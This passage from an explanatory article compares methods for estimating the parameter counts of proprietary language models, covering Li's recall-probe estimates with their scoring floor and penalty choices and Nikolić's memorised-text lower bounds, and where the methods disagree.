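GPT-5.5 answers 82.6% of the questions correctly, so the exponent is 3.67 and the estimated parameter count is about 4.7T. A one-point change in accuracy changes the estimate by 16%, and a five-point change doubles or halves it. Li gives a 90% band of 1.5T to 15.1T. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than 1T parameters, and the largest has 1.6T, so the estimate also depends on the line staying straight well beyond the data.

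The revised version of Li's paper gives an estimate of 4.7T parameters for GPT-5.5, the third published from almost the same questions. The first version gave 9.7T. Benjamin and Lawrence then changed the scoring, removed flawed questions and got about 1.5T.

#### How a floor inflated the first estimates

The first version scored a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, and averaged the scores within each tier of obscurity. Small models guess wrongly on many obscure questions, so their scores on the hard tiers were negative. The paper stated that these negative scores counted in full, but Benjamin and Lawrence found that they were set to zero in the released results.

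In a hypothetical test with an easy and a hard tier, the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A 1B model answers 60% of the easy questions correctly and 40% wrongly, so it scores 20 on that tier. On the hard tier, it answers none correctly, gets 80% wrong and refuses the rest, so it scores −80.

| Model | Easy tier | Hard tier | Average without floor | Average with floor |
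|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 1B | 20 | −80 | −30 | 10 |
| Open, 1T | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Proprietary, size unknown | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

With the floor, the open models' average rises from 10 to 50 over a thousandfold increase in size, or 13.3 points per tenfold increase. The proprietary model scores 10 points more than the 1T model. That corresponds to three-quarters of a tenfold step, or a factor of 5.6, so its estimated size is 5.6T. Without the floor, the average rises from −30 to 50, or 26.7 points per tenfold increase. The same 10 points then correspond to a factor of 2.4, for an estimate of 2.4T. The estimates differ only because the floor raises the small model's score, which flattens the line and makes the same 10-point lead correspond to a larger difference in size.

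The real data followed this pattern. Removing the floor lowered the average score of open models under 1B parameters from about 5% to −39%, but lowered the average for those above 500B only from 57% to 51%. An extra 10 points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 in the original fit and by 2.3 without the floor.

Removing the floor also made the line fit less well. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% band widened from a factor of 3.0 on either side to a factor of 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence showed that the first estimates depended on an undocumented choice, but their method predicts the sizes of known models less accurately. They warn readers not to take 1.5T as the true size of GPT-5.5.

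#### Questions with more than one answer

Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly on the hard tiers. They flagged 86 of the 345 questions about computer scientists because at least two researchers with 50 or more citations shared the name. The other 45 came from Wikidata. In one, about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer is Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

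Such questions hurt strong models most under the original scoring. A model that answers about a different researcher with the same name gets −1 instead of 1, whereas a model that knows neither researcher and refuses gets 0. A shared name does not always cause an error, since a model may still answer about the intended person.

Li's later audit flagged 89 questions under a stricter rule, which required a namesake who had at least 100 citations and worked at another institution. Removing those questions changed the leading models' estimates by less than 5%, so ambiguous questions have little effect under the revised scoring. Benjamin and Lawrence also attribute the very large first estimates mainly to the floor.

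#### Guesses and refusals

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. This solves the problem in the code but favours models that guess. On the hardest tier, the best models now score 22% to 28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky or partly informed guesses.

Changing the penalty raises the size estimates for some developers' models and lowers them for others. With the penalty but without the floor, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated 1.5T parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1T for Claude Opus 4.7. Without the penalty, Li's estimates are 4.7T and 738B, which takes GPT-5.5 from 1.4 times the size of Opus 4.7 to more than six times. Li tried penalties from 0 to 2 points and found that the estimates moved by a factor of two to three depending on the developer, while R² varied by no more than 0.03, so the quality of the fit cannot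 show which penalty is right.

Refusals lower an estimate because they count as missing knowledge. Suppose a model could answer 75% of the questions but declines whenever it is slightly unsure and answers only 62%. Those 13 points reduce its estimated size by a factor of 6.6. Claude Opus may be a real case. With thinking off, the estimates are:

| Model | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 892B |
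| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3T |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 538B |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236B |

If the estimates were accurate, Anthropic would have shrunk the model by more than four-fifths in two releases. Li considers this unlikely, because the later versions refuse far more often and a mild penalty for wrong answers largely restores the expected order. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

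These size estimates are not strict bounds, however. In Li's check on models of known size, NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B was estimated at about 490B parameters, seven times its actual size, and two versions of Llama 70B at about four times theirs. A model needs enough parameters to hold the facts it recalls, but the fitted line shows how much typical open models recall at a given size, and an unusually well-trained model can recall more.

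The thinking setting adds more uncertainty. In the first version, thinking raised Grok-4.20's estimated size from 110B to 540B, and after Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections the estimate with thinking was still 3.9 times the estimate without it. Li's table lists whichever version of each model scored higher, which pushes the published estimates upward.

### Memorised text

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measured how well models had memorised 37 texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. Each model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and predicts the next word. Larger models are right more often. Nearly every large training set contains these texts, usually many times over, so differences in training data should matter less than they do for obscure facts.

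Nikolić sampled 100 positions at each of six fragment lengths in every text and worded the request five ways. A position counted as correct if any wording produced the right word. Four obscure recent works provided a baseline for how often models predict the right word in texts they haven't memorised. Including these works, testing one model took 123,000 requests. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which ruled out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro.

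The results give each model a list of 444 accuracy figures. Principal component analysis, a standard way of combining correlated measurements, reduces the list to the single number z that best separates the models. Nikolić then fitted z to the sizes of 19 dense open models with 8B to 405B parameters:

Parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

An increase of 1 in z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound.

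A second method compares the unknown model with each dense model, text by text. If the unknown model does significantly better, Nikolić concludes that it is larger. The size of the largest dense model it beats is another lower bound, and the final result is the higher of the two bounds. In comparisons between dense models, about 9% of the "larger" verdicts were wrong. Such an error is more likely to affect the result because the method picks the largest model beaten across many comparisons. The method also cannot give a bound above 405B, the size of the largest dense model in the set.

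On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, every final bound was below the true total parameter count, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Because the ratio varies this much, multiplying a bound by a fixed number can't give the real size. For example, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro both have about 1T parameters, but their bounds were 405B and 111B.

Nikolić argues that the estimate for a mixture-of-experts model should never exceed its total parameter count, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the formula gave 302B for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176B parameters. The final bound stayed below the true size only because it is half the estimate. The bounds for proprietary models are therefore not guaranteed to hold, although the method has a good record with 16 models.

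Training can also lower the estimate. A developer might teach a model not to recite books, and heavy specialisation in code could make it forget literature. In either case, the bound on the model's size would remain valid but be looser.

### Where the methods disagree

The next table compares the methods on five proprietary models. Nikolić published the lower bounds and the direct estimates from the formula. The recall estimate for GPT-4o comes from putting Li's accuracy figure of 65.4% into the inverted formula. The ranges are 90% bands.

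| Model | Speed and price | Memorised text, lower bound | Memorised text, estimate | Revised recall probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200B | 111B | 139B | 0.4T (0.1–1.2T) |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 111B | 122B | 2.2T (0.7–6.9T) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 111B | 163B | 1.1T (0.3–3.4T) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 405B | 563B | 0.8T (0.2–2.5T) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 433B | 866B | 1.6T (0.5–5.1T) |

None of the lower bounds rules out a recall estimate, but this only weakly supports the probes, because the bounds are low and the bands are wide. Li's first version estimated 720B parameters for GPT-4o and 5.3T for Opus 4.6, and the bounds would not have ruled out those estimates either.

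The methods give different size ratios for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Erdil's figures imply that GPT-4 is nine times as large as GPT-4o. GPT-4 scores only 3.2 points higher on the recall probes, which implies a ratio of 1.6. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o much better on facts, or GPT-4's mixture of experts may have stored fewer facts than its size allowed. Without published sizes, there is no way to tell which method is closer.

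The two kinds of estimate differ most for GPT-4.1. It is larger than Claude Opus 4.6 according to the recall probes, but one-seventh as large according to memorised text. Among Nikolić's 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the lowest direct estimate was 19.8% of the true size. If GPT-4.1 had 2.2T parameters, the memorised-text estimate of 122B would be less than 6% of its true size. Even at the bottom of Li's band, 677B, it would be 18%. Either OpenAI's training affected one of the two signals unusually strongly, or at least one of the estimates is far off.
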